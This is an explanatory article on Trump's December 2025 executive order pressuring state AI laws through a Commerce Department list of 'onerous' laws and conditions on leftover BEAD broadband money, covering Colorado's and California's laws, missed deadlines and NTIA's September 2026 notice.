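# Federal funding and reporting conditions on state AI laws in Trump's December 2025 executive order

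## What the order says and where it came from

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to restrain state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had not yet passed a general AI law, and states had begun to write their own. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, and California had passed a frontier AI law (one that requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans or report incidents).

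The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses several federal agencies to put pressure on states over their AI laws. A new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department is to sue over these laws. The Commerce Department is to publish an evaluation that names "onerous" state laws (the Commerce list), and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is to withhold some broadband money from the states on that list. Other agencies are to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, is to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.

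### Why a president cannot repeal a state law

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, statutes, and the rules agencies make under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary on the leaked draft for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) concludes that Congress could preempt some state AI laws by statute, but that a president generally cannot do so alone and the draft did not claim to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads the signed order the same way. Signing the order did not itself change companies' duties under state AI laws.

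A president can direct the executive branch to use the powers it already has, and the order tries to do so in four ways. Federal lawyers can ask a court to strike down a state law. Agencies can attach funding conditions, which are requirements that a state must meet to receive or keep federal money. A regulator can make a rule that preempts state law if a statute allows it. The White House can also send Congress a bill.

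The order gives the agencies no new power. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, noted that the draft's section on lawsuits gave the Justice Department no new authority, and the same is true of the provisions on grants. An agency may impose only the conditions that the Constitution and the statute authorizing the grant allow, and what they allow here is contested. The drafters evidently saw this limit, since the broadband exclusion applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

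### Who must do what, and when

Sections 3 to 8 contain the order's instructions. Most deadlines run from the day of signing, so a 90-day period ended on 11 March 2026.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Due | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the Task Force | 10 January 2026 (30 days) | Signing |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the Commerce list | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Signing |
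| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NTIA | Issue a notice on broadband money (the AI policy notice) | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Signing |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Assess discretionary grants, those whose recipients an agency chooses, and determine whether AI conditions are possible | No date | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Publication of the list |
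| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Signing |
| 8 | Two White House advisers, for AI and crypto and for science and technology | Prepare a bill to preempt conflicting state laws | No date | None |

Some of these duties require less than they seem to. Section 5(b) only requires agencies to find out whether they may attach conditions. The FCC chairman must open a proceeding "to determine whether" to adopt a standard, but could close it without adopting one. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, must issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". As Bullock points out, a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own.

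The order requires the Secretary of Commerce to list onerous state laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

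Both the broadband condition and the reporting standard depend on this list. The AI policy notice must declare ineligible the states whose onerous laws the Secretary has identified. NTIA could issue the notice without a list, but the exclusion would then apply to no state. The FCC chairman's 90 days begin only when the list is published. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list, which delayed both measures. The Task Force does not have to wait for the list, since it may sue over any state AI law that is inconsistent with the order's policy. Strictly, the other grant-making agencies do not have to wait either, because section 5(b) covers any state law that conflicts with that policy and includes listed laws only as an example.

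### The broadband money

The funds in section 5(a) come from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, a November 2021 public-works law. It provided $42.45 billion for the new Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to bring high-speed internet to places without it. NTIA makes grants to states and territories, which then choose the providers that build the networks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Broadband Deployment* (2026).

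In June 2023 NTIA assigned a share to each of 56 recipients: the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. *NTIA Broadband Programs* (2026), a status report from the Commerce Department's inspector general, puts the 56 awards at $41.6 billion in total and the amount drawn down by the end of October 2025 at about $341 million, less than 1 percent. When Trump signed the order six weeks later, nearly all of the money was awarded but unspent, which is part of what makes it useful as leverage.

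NTIA had to approve each state's initial proposal and then a final proposal naming the chosen providers. A state could spend money it did not need for construction on related "non-deployment" uses. These included workforce training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital skills lessons, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

The Trump administration rewrote the rules in June 2025 under the name "Benefit of the Bargain". Its notice, NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, made four changes that matter here:

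- It ended the preference for fiber-optic cable, so that satellite and fixed wireless services could compete on equal terms if they met the speed requirements.
- It made states choose the combination of bids with the lowest cost to the program. Other merits, such as faster construction, counted only between bids within 15 percent of the cheapest.
- It cancelled the selections that states had already made and required at least one new round of bidding everywhere, with final plans due in 90 days.
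- It withdrew approval for all non-deployment activities and promised guidance on them later.

The notice made states that were nearly finished start again. One was Louisiana, which already had a preliminary roster of providers and a plan for its full allotment of about $1.36 billion, which NTIA's earlier leadership had approved, according to the law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). GAO later concluded that NTIA should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect, MeriTalk reported.

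The new rounds came in far cheaper. In February 2026, with 50 of the 56 final plans approved, NTIA estimated the savings at $21 billion, about half of the program. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) credits competition and larger private contributions. The trade publication Fierce Network puts more weight on the shift from fiber to cheap satellite service. Both explanations can be true, because a lowest-cost rule increases competition among bidders and favors the cheapest technology. Nebraska, an extreme case, spent about $44.5 million of its allocation and had roughly $340 million left. By September 2026 NTIA had approved all 56 plans, and about $21 billion still remained.

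Section 5(a) of the order requires the AI policy notice to set conditions for this "remaining funding" but to exclude listed states from "non-deployment funds". In its January invitation to a public hearing on the savings, NTIA (2026) called the whole saved sum "nondeployment" funds, as did reporters. If the terms mean the same thing, a listed state could lose its entire share of the $21 billion, but it would lose less, possibly much less, if non-deployment funds are only what states would spend on things other than networks. The distinction began to matter in practice in September 2026, when NTIA let states use some of the remaining funds for a second round of construction and left non-deployment uses to separate guidance.

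### From the Senate's proposal to the signed order

The idea of using BEAD against state AI laws came from Congress. In the spring of 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules exclude provisions that are mainly about non-budgetary policy from such a bill, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, recast the ban as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to be eligible for a share of an additional $500 million in BEAD money for AI infrastructure.

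Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. Cruz's committee maintained that the pause would bind a state only if it chose to take part of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that new money worth 1.2 percent of the program would put conditions on all of the program's funding. LawAI found support for Cantwell in a new clause that would have let the Commerce Department withdraw BEAD grants it had already awarded if a state broke the pause. Bullock's later reading of the final drafts partly reconciles the two positions, since it holds that a state was safe if it declined the new money but put its existing BEAD money at risk too if it accepted any.

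Opposition crossed party lines and included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a shorter pause of five years with some exemptions, then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. By then this version had almost no support in the Senate, but the vote is a poor measure of senators' views on preemption itself, because Cruz, who had negotiated the shorter pause, must also have voted to delete the provision.

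The idea's backers in the executive branch still supported it. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had supported the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also supported it, and the Center for American Progress quoted him praising the bill because it would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Under the order, Lutnick's department draws up the list, and the offices of Sacks and Kratsios write the proposed legislation.

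In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to pass a moratorium, through the annual defense bill. Meanwhile, a draft executive order dated 19 November leaked. Reuters described it the same day in *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2025), and the news site Transformer published the full text. The White House reportedly held the draft back while Congress debated, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*. Congress again passed no moratorium, and Trump signed a revised version of the order in December.

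The machinery is nearly the same in both texts. A comparison with the draft, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, turns up these main changes:

- **California.** The draft attacked California's law as a burdensome disclosure statute that rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The signed order names only Colorado.
- **"Onerous" laws.** Under the draft, any state with a law on the Commerce list would have lost non-deployment funds. The signed text confines this to "onerous" laws on the list. The extra word has a job to do, because the final section 4 also lets the Secretary list state laws that promote innovation.
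- **Exemptions.** Section 8(b), which puts child safety and some other subjects outside the proposed federal bill, is new.

California gained only a limited benefit from its removal, because the Secretary must still list laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure, as opponents say frontier AI laws do. The reporting standard in section 6 is presumably aimed at the same laws.

Bullock identifies two other differences between the order and the Senate's proposal. The Senate's condition would have been a statute, and a condition that is lawful when Congress writes it can be unlawful when an agency imposes it without authority from Congress. The Senate's condition also would have applied to states that accepted new money, while the order threatens funds that NTIA had already allocated, in any state whose laws the administration finds objectionable.

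### The administration's case

The order's opening section says the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, which American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It gives three reasons why state laws are an obstacle. First, state-by-state regulation creates fifty different regimes, and complying with them is hardest for start-ups. Second, state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". Third, some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders and so impinge on interstate commerce. The section says the administration must check the worst of these laws itself until Congress sets a national standard.

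Trump made the first point more bluntly at the signing, warning of "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. This was inaccurate about the laws then in dispute, since neither Colorado's nor California's required a company to seek approval for a model. The underlying worry is more reasonable, because small companies often can't employ lawyers to follow many sets of rules, as large ones can, even if no single set is severe.

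The order gives one example to support its charge of bias, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". It says the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The dispute is over what counts as a true result. A model that learns from past hiring or lending decisions will repeat whatever discrimination those decisions contained. The administration treats correcting that pattern as falsification. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Colorado to answer that its law stops unlawful discrimination from perpetuating itself. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed the law, was nevertheless willing to support federal preemption to get rid of it.

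The complaint about interstate commerce is a legal claim, and its strength will vary from law to law, depending largely on whether a developer can adapt a product for users in one state or must change it for everyone. Bullock thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed against the best-known state laws, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that a state law generally survives such a challenge if it does not favor local businesses over outsiders.

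None of these reasons connects AI regulation to rural internet service. Section 5(a) leaves that to NTIA, whose notice "must also describe" how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks, the AI applications that rely on them, and the program's goal of universal access. The order thus assumes that these threats exist and leaves NTIA to find the evidence.

### What the exemptions cover

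The signed order's exemption for state child-safety laws applies only to the federal bill that two advisers are to draft. Under Section 8(b), they may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside), on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exemptions. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore call a child-safety law onerous, and the state could lose broadband money over it, even though the administration has ruled out asking Congress to preempt that law.

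Stanford CIS (2025), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, observes that dozens of states have laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material alone, and that a federal challenge to every state AI law "simply does not scale". This is persuasive for lawsuits, which require staff and take years, but less so for the funding condition, because adding another law to a list takes the Commerce Department very little work.

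## The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws

Section 4 of the order directs Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. He must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy of a minimally burdensome national framework, and laws that he thinks the Task Force should challenge in court. A law can fall into both groups, but a state risks losing broadband money only if one of its laws is identified as onerous.

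### How a law gets on the list

The order gives Lutnick very little guidance on which laws are onerous. It sets no cost threshold and does not require him to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. Nearly any requirement on AI companies is in some tension with a policy of minimal burden, so the list depends heavily on how he interprets "onerous."

The order does not define a "State AI law." In S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), Ryan Thompson of the law firm Hogan Lovells named Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act as one of the most likely targets. The 2008 act controls the collection of fingerprints and face scans and does not mention AI.

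Section 4 requires the list to include, at a minimum, laws that "require" models to alter truthful outputs and laws that "may compel" developers or deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use) to make unconstitutional disclosures. "May compel" is the looser wording, so it gives Lutnick more discretion over disclosure laws than over laws on outputs.

Read strictly, the order does not call every law of these two kinds onerous. A state could argue that its law was listed without being onerous, as a law listed for promoting innovation would be. Commerce would probably reject that argument, because the order makes these two kinds of law the minimum that an evaluation of onerous laws must cover.

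Before publishing the list, Lutnick must consult four White House officials: the special advisor for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for economic policy and for science and technology, and the White House counsel. The order does not require him to consult anyone else, publish a draft, take comments or hear from a state before naming its law. It also gives states no procedure for objecting afterwards or for getting an amended law off the list. A state could still sue under other federal law, but a court might well refuse to hear the case until an agency had withheld money, because the list has no legal effect of its own.

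Politicians had no formal way to take part, so they wrote letters. On 19 February, Evans, a House Republican from Colorado, and his New York colleague Nick Langworthy urged Lutnick to list three measures from their own states: Colorado's 2024 law, New York's frontier AI law (the RAISE Act) and New York City's Local Law 144, which makes employers test AI hiring tools for unequal effects (Evans 2026). They acknowledge in the letter that the third is a city ordinance. The order covers only "State AI laws", and it would be odd for a state to lose money over a rule that its legislature did not write.

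### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law is the only state law that the order describes, so a list published on time would almost certainly have included it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the law required deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had a similar duty. High-risk systems are those that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment.

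A company could meet its duty under Colorado's law by testing an AI system, having a person review its decisions, or not using it for a particular purpose. The law did not require anyone to change a model's outputs, and Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that it did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias. The order also omits the word "unlawful" when it quotes the statute. Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so a result that discrimination law already allowed was not a breach.

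The FTC gave the administration's answer, which concerns incentives, in a July 2026 proposed policy statement on the order's same phrase about truthful outputs. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objected that Colorado had made AI companies responsible for disparate impact (worse results for one group, regardless of intent), even when a customer's foreseeable use of the output caused it. A developer cannot supervise all its customers, so it may adjust the model instead. This is a fair point about what the law would have encouraged, but section 4 covers laws that "require" altered outputs, and a law does not require them if a company can comply in other ways.

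The word "truthful" is harder to apply. It suits answers to factual questions, but Colorado was mostly regulating scores and rankings. An estimate that an applicant has a 30 percent chance of defaulting on a loan is neither true nor false of that applicant, although a lender can check such estimates against what happens to thousands of borrowers. If the lender switches to a model that is just as accurate overall but rejects fewer people from a protected group, the switch changes the outputs without replacing true ones with false ones. The administration has a better case if the new model is less accurate. Ropes & Gray consider the phrase's meaning uncertain, and Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy" or "truthfulness".

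Moriarty also argues, in reply to the FTC, that a company could obey both Colorado and federal law by telling users that it adjusts its outputs. This rebuts the FTC's theory, because the FTC can act only if a company misleads people. But it would not keep a law off the Commerce list, because the test in section 4 is whether a law requires altered outputs, not whether anyone is deceived.

Lutnick could also call the law onerous without arguing about truth. Evans and Langworthy mostly took this approach. They cited an estimate by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the law could leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030, and they took the legislature's decision to delay the law from February to June 2026 as an admission that it was not ready. The estimate is a forecast made before anyone had to comply with the law, but the order does not require better evidence.

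Colorado has since repealed the discrimination provision, Stateline reported in July 2026. Because the list covers existing laws, Commerce would now have to judge the replacement, which the order does not mention. Commerce may list that law too. The FTC's proposed statement raises similar concerns about it because AI companies might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

### California's SB 53 and compelled speech

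The leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but the signed order does not name it. The law requires developers of large advanced models to create protocols to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Developers must publish these protocols, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell a state office about serious safety incidents. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

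Section 4's clause on truthful outputs does not cover SB 53, which does not regulate what a model tells its users. The disclosure clause might, because most of SB 53's requirements are to disclose or report information. But that clause covers only disclosure requirements that would violate the Constitution, so whether SB 53 meets this part of the test depends on the First Amendment.

The argument against SB 53 starts from the rule that the government may not force people to speak, just as it may not silence them. When a state dictates the content of speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. SB 53 requires a company to publish how its product might contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do about it. Opponents can argue that these are opinions on a disputed question,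 and that a company that thinks the danger is imaginary has to write as if it were real.

They can also cite as precedent a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

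The main reply is that businesses routinely have to disclose facts about their products, and courts review such rules far more leniently. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. On this view, a list of the tests a developer ran, or a notice that a safety incident occurred, resembles a list of ingredients or a report of a drug's side effects. SB 53 also lets developers write their own protocols, so they don't have to adopt the state's opinion of the risk.

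It is arguable whether *Zauderer*, which concerned advertising, extends to safety protocols. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient standard to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, partly because the notices did not concern the clinics' own services and the subject was controversial. SB 53's disclosures clearly avoid the first problem, since they concern the developer's own models. A published assessment of catastrophic risk might still be considered controversial, because it mixes fact with prediction. Incident reports are easier to defend because they record events and go to a regulator. A court could therefore uphold some parts of SB 53 and strike down others.

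Lutnick could list a law without waiting for a court to rule on it, because the order's phrase "may compel" covers laws whose validity is in doubt. His opinion would not bind any judge. He could also call California's SB 53 onerous without relying on the First Amendment. The claim that state laws burden start-ups most would not help him much, though, because SB 53's fullest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shares many of SB 53's requirements and faces much the same arguments.

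### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. After the order was signed, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought it unclear whether Commerce would list SB 243 or New York's AI companion law.

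Read literally, the order could cover SB 243 under both the truthful-output and disclosure headings. The law requires a chatbot to withhold an accurate answer when a suicidal user asks about methods, which alters a truthful output. The administration surely did not intend this, but section 4 does not exclude it. The disclosure heading is less of a threat to the law. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is factual and uncontroversial, so the requirement should pass under *Zauderer*.

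The order protects child-safety laws only from the bill that the White House advisers were to draft. Some accounts go further than the text and say that it spares these laws altogether. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes them as carved out of the federal preemption efforts, and S&P Global gives a similar account.

A White House promise would probably keep SB 243 off the list. ABC News reported in June 2026 that the White House had said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children. The promise does not bind Lutnick as the order does, and its wording is too broad to be taken literally, since it would cover Colorado's 2024 law, titled "Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems", which the administration targeted.

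### The missed deadline

Lutnick had until 11 March 2026 to publish the list. Some web pages say that he did so on that day, but they appear to have mistaken the deadline for the publication date. Axios's *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation. The department did not answer Axios's request for comment, and a White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. The law firm Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, an undated post written after 20 March, also found that Commerce had not published an evaluation.

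The list was very probably still unpublished in early December 2026, nine months after it was due, though the later evidence is indirect. On 29 September, Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that the AI policy notice, due the same day as the list, had not come out, but the article did not mention the list. No news outlet appears to have reported the list's publication by early December. That does not prove that Commerce published nothing, but state lawmakers estimated that most states had hundreds of millions of dollars in leftover broadband money, and a list that put some states' share at risk would have made news.

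Commerce has not publicly explained the delay. Axios described the overdue tasks as difficult because agencies had little time and needed policies that could survive in court. Colorado's repeal of the only law the order named as an example probably made the list harder to compile.

### What the missing list holds up

The lack of a list affects the broadband exclusion most, because without one the exclusion applies to no state. For now, that includes even Colorado. The order's opening section criticizes the state, but that does not count as identification under section 4. A legislature that wanted to protect its broadband money by amending an AI law also could not find out which provisions Commerce objects to.

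The order gives the FCC 90 days from the publication of the Commerce Department's list to open a proceeding on a reporting standard. Commerce has not published the list, so the 90 days have not begun and the FCC is not late, although Proskauer gives the deadline as 11 March 2026.

Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* attributed the Task Force's lack of lawsuits partly to the order's sequence, in which Commerce first names laws for referral. The Justice Department may have planned to work that way, but section 3 does not require it to, and the department did not wait for Commerce in Colorado's case. It supported a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the state's 2024 law, according to Stateline.

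Two other parts of the order also went ahead. The White House published its recommendations for a federal law on 20 March, and the FTC issued its proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late. Agencies that make discretionary grants can also act, but without a list each must decide for itself which state laws conflict with the order's policy, and two agencies could disagree about the same law.

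## The condition on broadband money

Section 5(a) of the order uses leftover BEAD money to pressure states with AI laws. By early December 2026, no state had lost any money because of it. NTIA had apparently not yet issued the AI policy notice, and it was withholding non-deployment funds from every state, whether or not the state regulated AI.

### How the exclusion works

A state loses money only if Commerce lists one of its laws as onerous, NTIA issues the AI policy notice, and NTIA then refuses to let the state spend non-deployment funds. Refusing would be simple in practice because NTIA withdrew its approval for all non-deployment activities in June 2025. Every state needs a new approval before it can pay for any of them, and NTIA would not have to recover money that a state had already received.

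A state with one onerous law, however minor, would lose as much as a state with ten. Section 5(a) also has no exception for a state that keeps its law but promises not to enforce it, although section 5(b), on other grants, does. NTIA might add one, because the notice is supposed to specify "the conditions under which States may be eligible" for the money. But a state that kept a listed law would still fit the order's description of an ineligible state. It would be safer for the state to repeal or amend the law and persuade Commerce to take it off the list.

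The order does not specify what happens to the withheld money. In a June 2026 letter, four House Democrats pointed to a rule in the BEAD statute that may apply (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). If a state does not use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must reallocate the unused amount to other states with approved plans. If the rule did apply, the exclusion would move money from listed states to unlisted ones and save the Treasury nothing. But the rule might not cover a state that left its money unused because NTIA barred it from spending it.

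### Which money the order covers

Section 5(a) sets conditions for the "remaining funding" in one sentence and bars listed states from "non-deployment funds" in the next. If "non-deployment funds" is the narrower term, a listed state could still receive money for building networks. The state would still have to meet any other conditions NTIA set, because the first sentence, as printed in the Federal Register, is not limited to AI.

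The BEAD statute does little to clarify the line between deployment and non-deployment. According to Roll Call, the uses it allows for leftover money include connecting "anchor" institutions such as schools and hospitals, mapping, installing internet equipment in apartment buildings, and helping people get online. It also allows any other use that NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. Officials and reporters usually call all of these uses non-deployment, although running a cable to a school is construction in the ordinary sense. NTIA would have to decide whether a listed state could still spend leftover money on such work.

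Each sentence also has a legal limit. The conditions in the first must be consistent with the parts of the BEAD statute that govern states' final plans and their use of the money. The exclusion in the second applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so NTIA must make it as broad as the law permits but need not go further. If the law permits no exclusion, as many critics maintain, NTIA could issue a notice that bars no state and still comply with the order.

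### Promises and delays, February to July 2026

Two days before Trump signed the order, 164 state legislators of both parties, from 28 states, urged Commerce to release the leftover broadband money. They warned that withholding more than $20 billion would defy Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (2025). Many people feared that the administration would return the money to the Treasury, because officials kept describing it as savings.

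Lutnick addressed that fear at a Senate hearing on 10 February 2026. He told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that returning the money "is not the plan" and promised to follow the statute exactly. If he believes the statute lets NTIA exclude a state, he could keep his word and still spend that state's money elsewhere.

NTIA held three listening sessions that month on how states should use the funds. More than 1,700 people attended, 175 spoke, and the agency received 188 written comments, according to NTIA (2026). Participants suggested workforce training, faster permitting, better emergency communications and a "clean up" effort for homes that still had no service. Community Networks' *NTIA Signals It Will Follow Law on Non-Deployment Funds* reported that speakers at one session mostly avoided the question of what the law required, and that several state attorneys general were ready to sue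 if NTIA denied their states the money.

States expected two documents in the second week of March: guidance on what they could buy with the money, and the AI policy notice, due on 11 March. On 6 March Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, said the agency was "taking additional time" over the guidance to review the comments. The AI policy notice did not appear either, and she did not mention it in her statement.

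Roth's explanation may be complete, since 188 comments on $21 billion take time to read. But the AI condition also gave NTIA a reason to wait. If NTIA had told states how to apply for non-deployment funds before it had Commerce's list, states with onerous AI laws could have applied too, and NTIA would have had to approve their plans or find another reason to delay them.

Members of both parties pressed for the money but wanted different things. In early March, Moran and two other Republican senators, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Susan Collins of Maine, asked for another round of construction grants, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Fischer also wanted to use leftover money for precision agriculture, which relies on connected farm equipment. The reports of these requests mention no objection to the AI condition. Republicans could get much of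 what they wanted even if NTIA barred a few states, unless their own state was one of them.

Three senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Frank Pallone, Doris Matsui and Yvette Clarke, wrote to Roth on 10 March that withholding funds over a state's AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal by the executive branch to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Their letter also warned that the condition could tie up BEAD in years of litigation (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026). A court fight over one state's share could delay plans in other states, especially if NTIA had meant to give them that money.

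Lutnick told senators on 22 April that he hoped to have a plan "over the next two months". No plan had appeared when Roth testified to a House subcommittee on 30 June. When its Republican chairman, Richard Hudson, asked about the delay, she promised guidance "this summer". When Matsui asked about AI, Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that "no final decision" had been made on the AI policy notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She added that whatever NTIA issued would comply with the law.

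The order requires a notice, and the deadline for it had passed sixteen weeks earlier. Roth still had to decide what the notice would say, and the legal limit in section 5(a) gives her real discretion over that. Her answer was consistent with a strict exclusion, a very weak one, or further delay. Matsui, who co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

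On 22 July, four state broadband directors said they still did not know how they could use the remaining broadband money and asked for flexibility, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Broadband Chiefs Await Guidance on $21 Billion of Remaining BEAD Funds* (2026).

### The September notice

On 3 September 2026 NTIA published a notice about the remaining funds, the Supplemental Deployment Policy Notice. It lets states spend some of the money on a second round of construction, for homes and businesses that lacked service but were not eligible in 2025. Some were removed from BEAD because another government program was supposed to cover them, but the provider then defaulted. In other cases a provider had overstated its coverage, or the federal maps had changed.

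The notice appears to contain no AI condition. Maynard Nexsen's *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round* (2026), a law firm's detailed summary of the eligible locations, funding limits and timetable, does not list one, and neither does a shorter summary by another firm, Lerman Senter (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), NTIA still has to specify in later guidance which states are ineligible for money because of their AI laws. A state with a frontier AI law can therefore join the second round on the same terms as any other state.

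NTIA begins the round by sending each state a list of possible locations. The state has 30 days to correct the list and another 7 to publish it. Internet providers, local governments and nonprofits then have 30 days to challenge a location by showing that it already has good service or soon will, and the state has 30 more to rule on these challenges. Challenges can remove locations but not add them. NTIA then reviews the final list and sets a spending limit. After that, the state has 90 days to take bids, and NTIA has 90 days to approve the results.

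The spending limit is the state's average cost per location in its main BEAD plan, multiplied by the number of new locations. A state can ask for more only in "extraordinary circumstances". The limit may be hard to stay within because, as Maynard Nexsen points out, the places that are still unserved may be among the most expensive to reach.

NTIA has not published a total for the round, but the formula allows a rough estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that the main plans cover about 3.79 million locations for about $18.2 billion, or roughly $4,800 each. It also cites an NTIA slide deck with a tentative count of 477,000 new locations. At the national average, these would cost about $2.3 billion, or 11 percent of the remaining funds. The actual limit will differ because NTIA calculates it separately for each state.

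Michael Santorelli, who directs a telecommunications policy institute at New York Law School, estimated a much higher cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion for up to a million locations. His count seems too broad, because the notice seems to cover only "unserved" locations, which lack even a basic connection. Broadband Portal's *Updated Analysis Estimates 1.1 Million Locations Could Remain Unfunded After BEAD* reports a similar total, but about 592,000 of those locations are "underserved," meaning they have a basic connection that falls short of the program's standard. It counts about 509,000 unserved locations, close to NTIA's own number. Santorelli's cost per location is also higher than the national average, which could be right if the remaining locations are unusually remote and NTIA grants many waivers.

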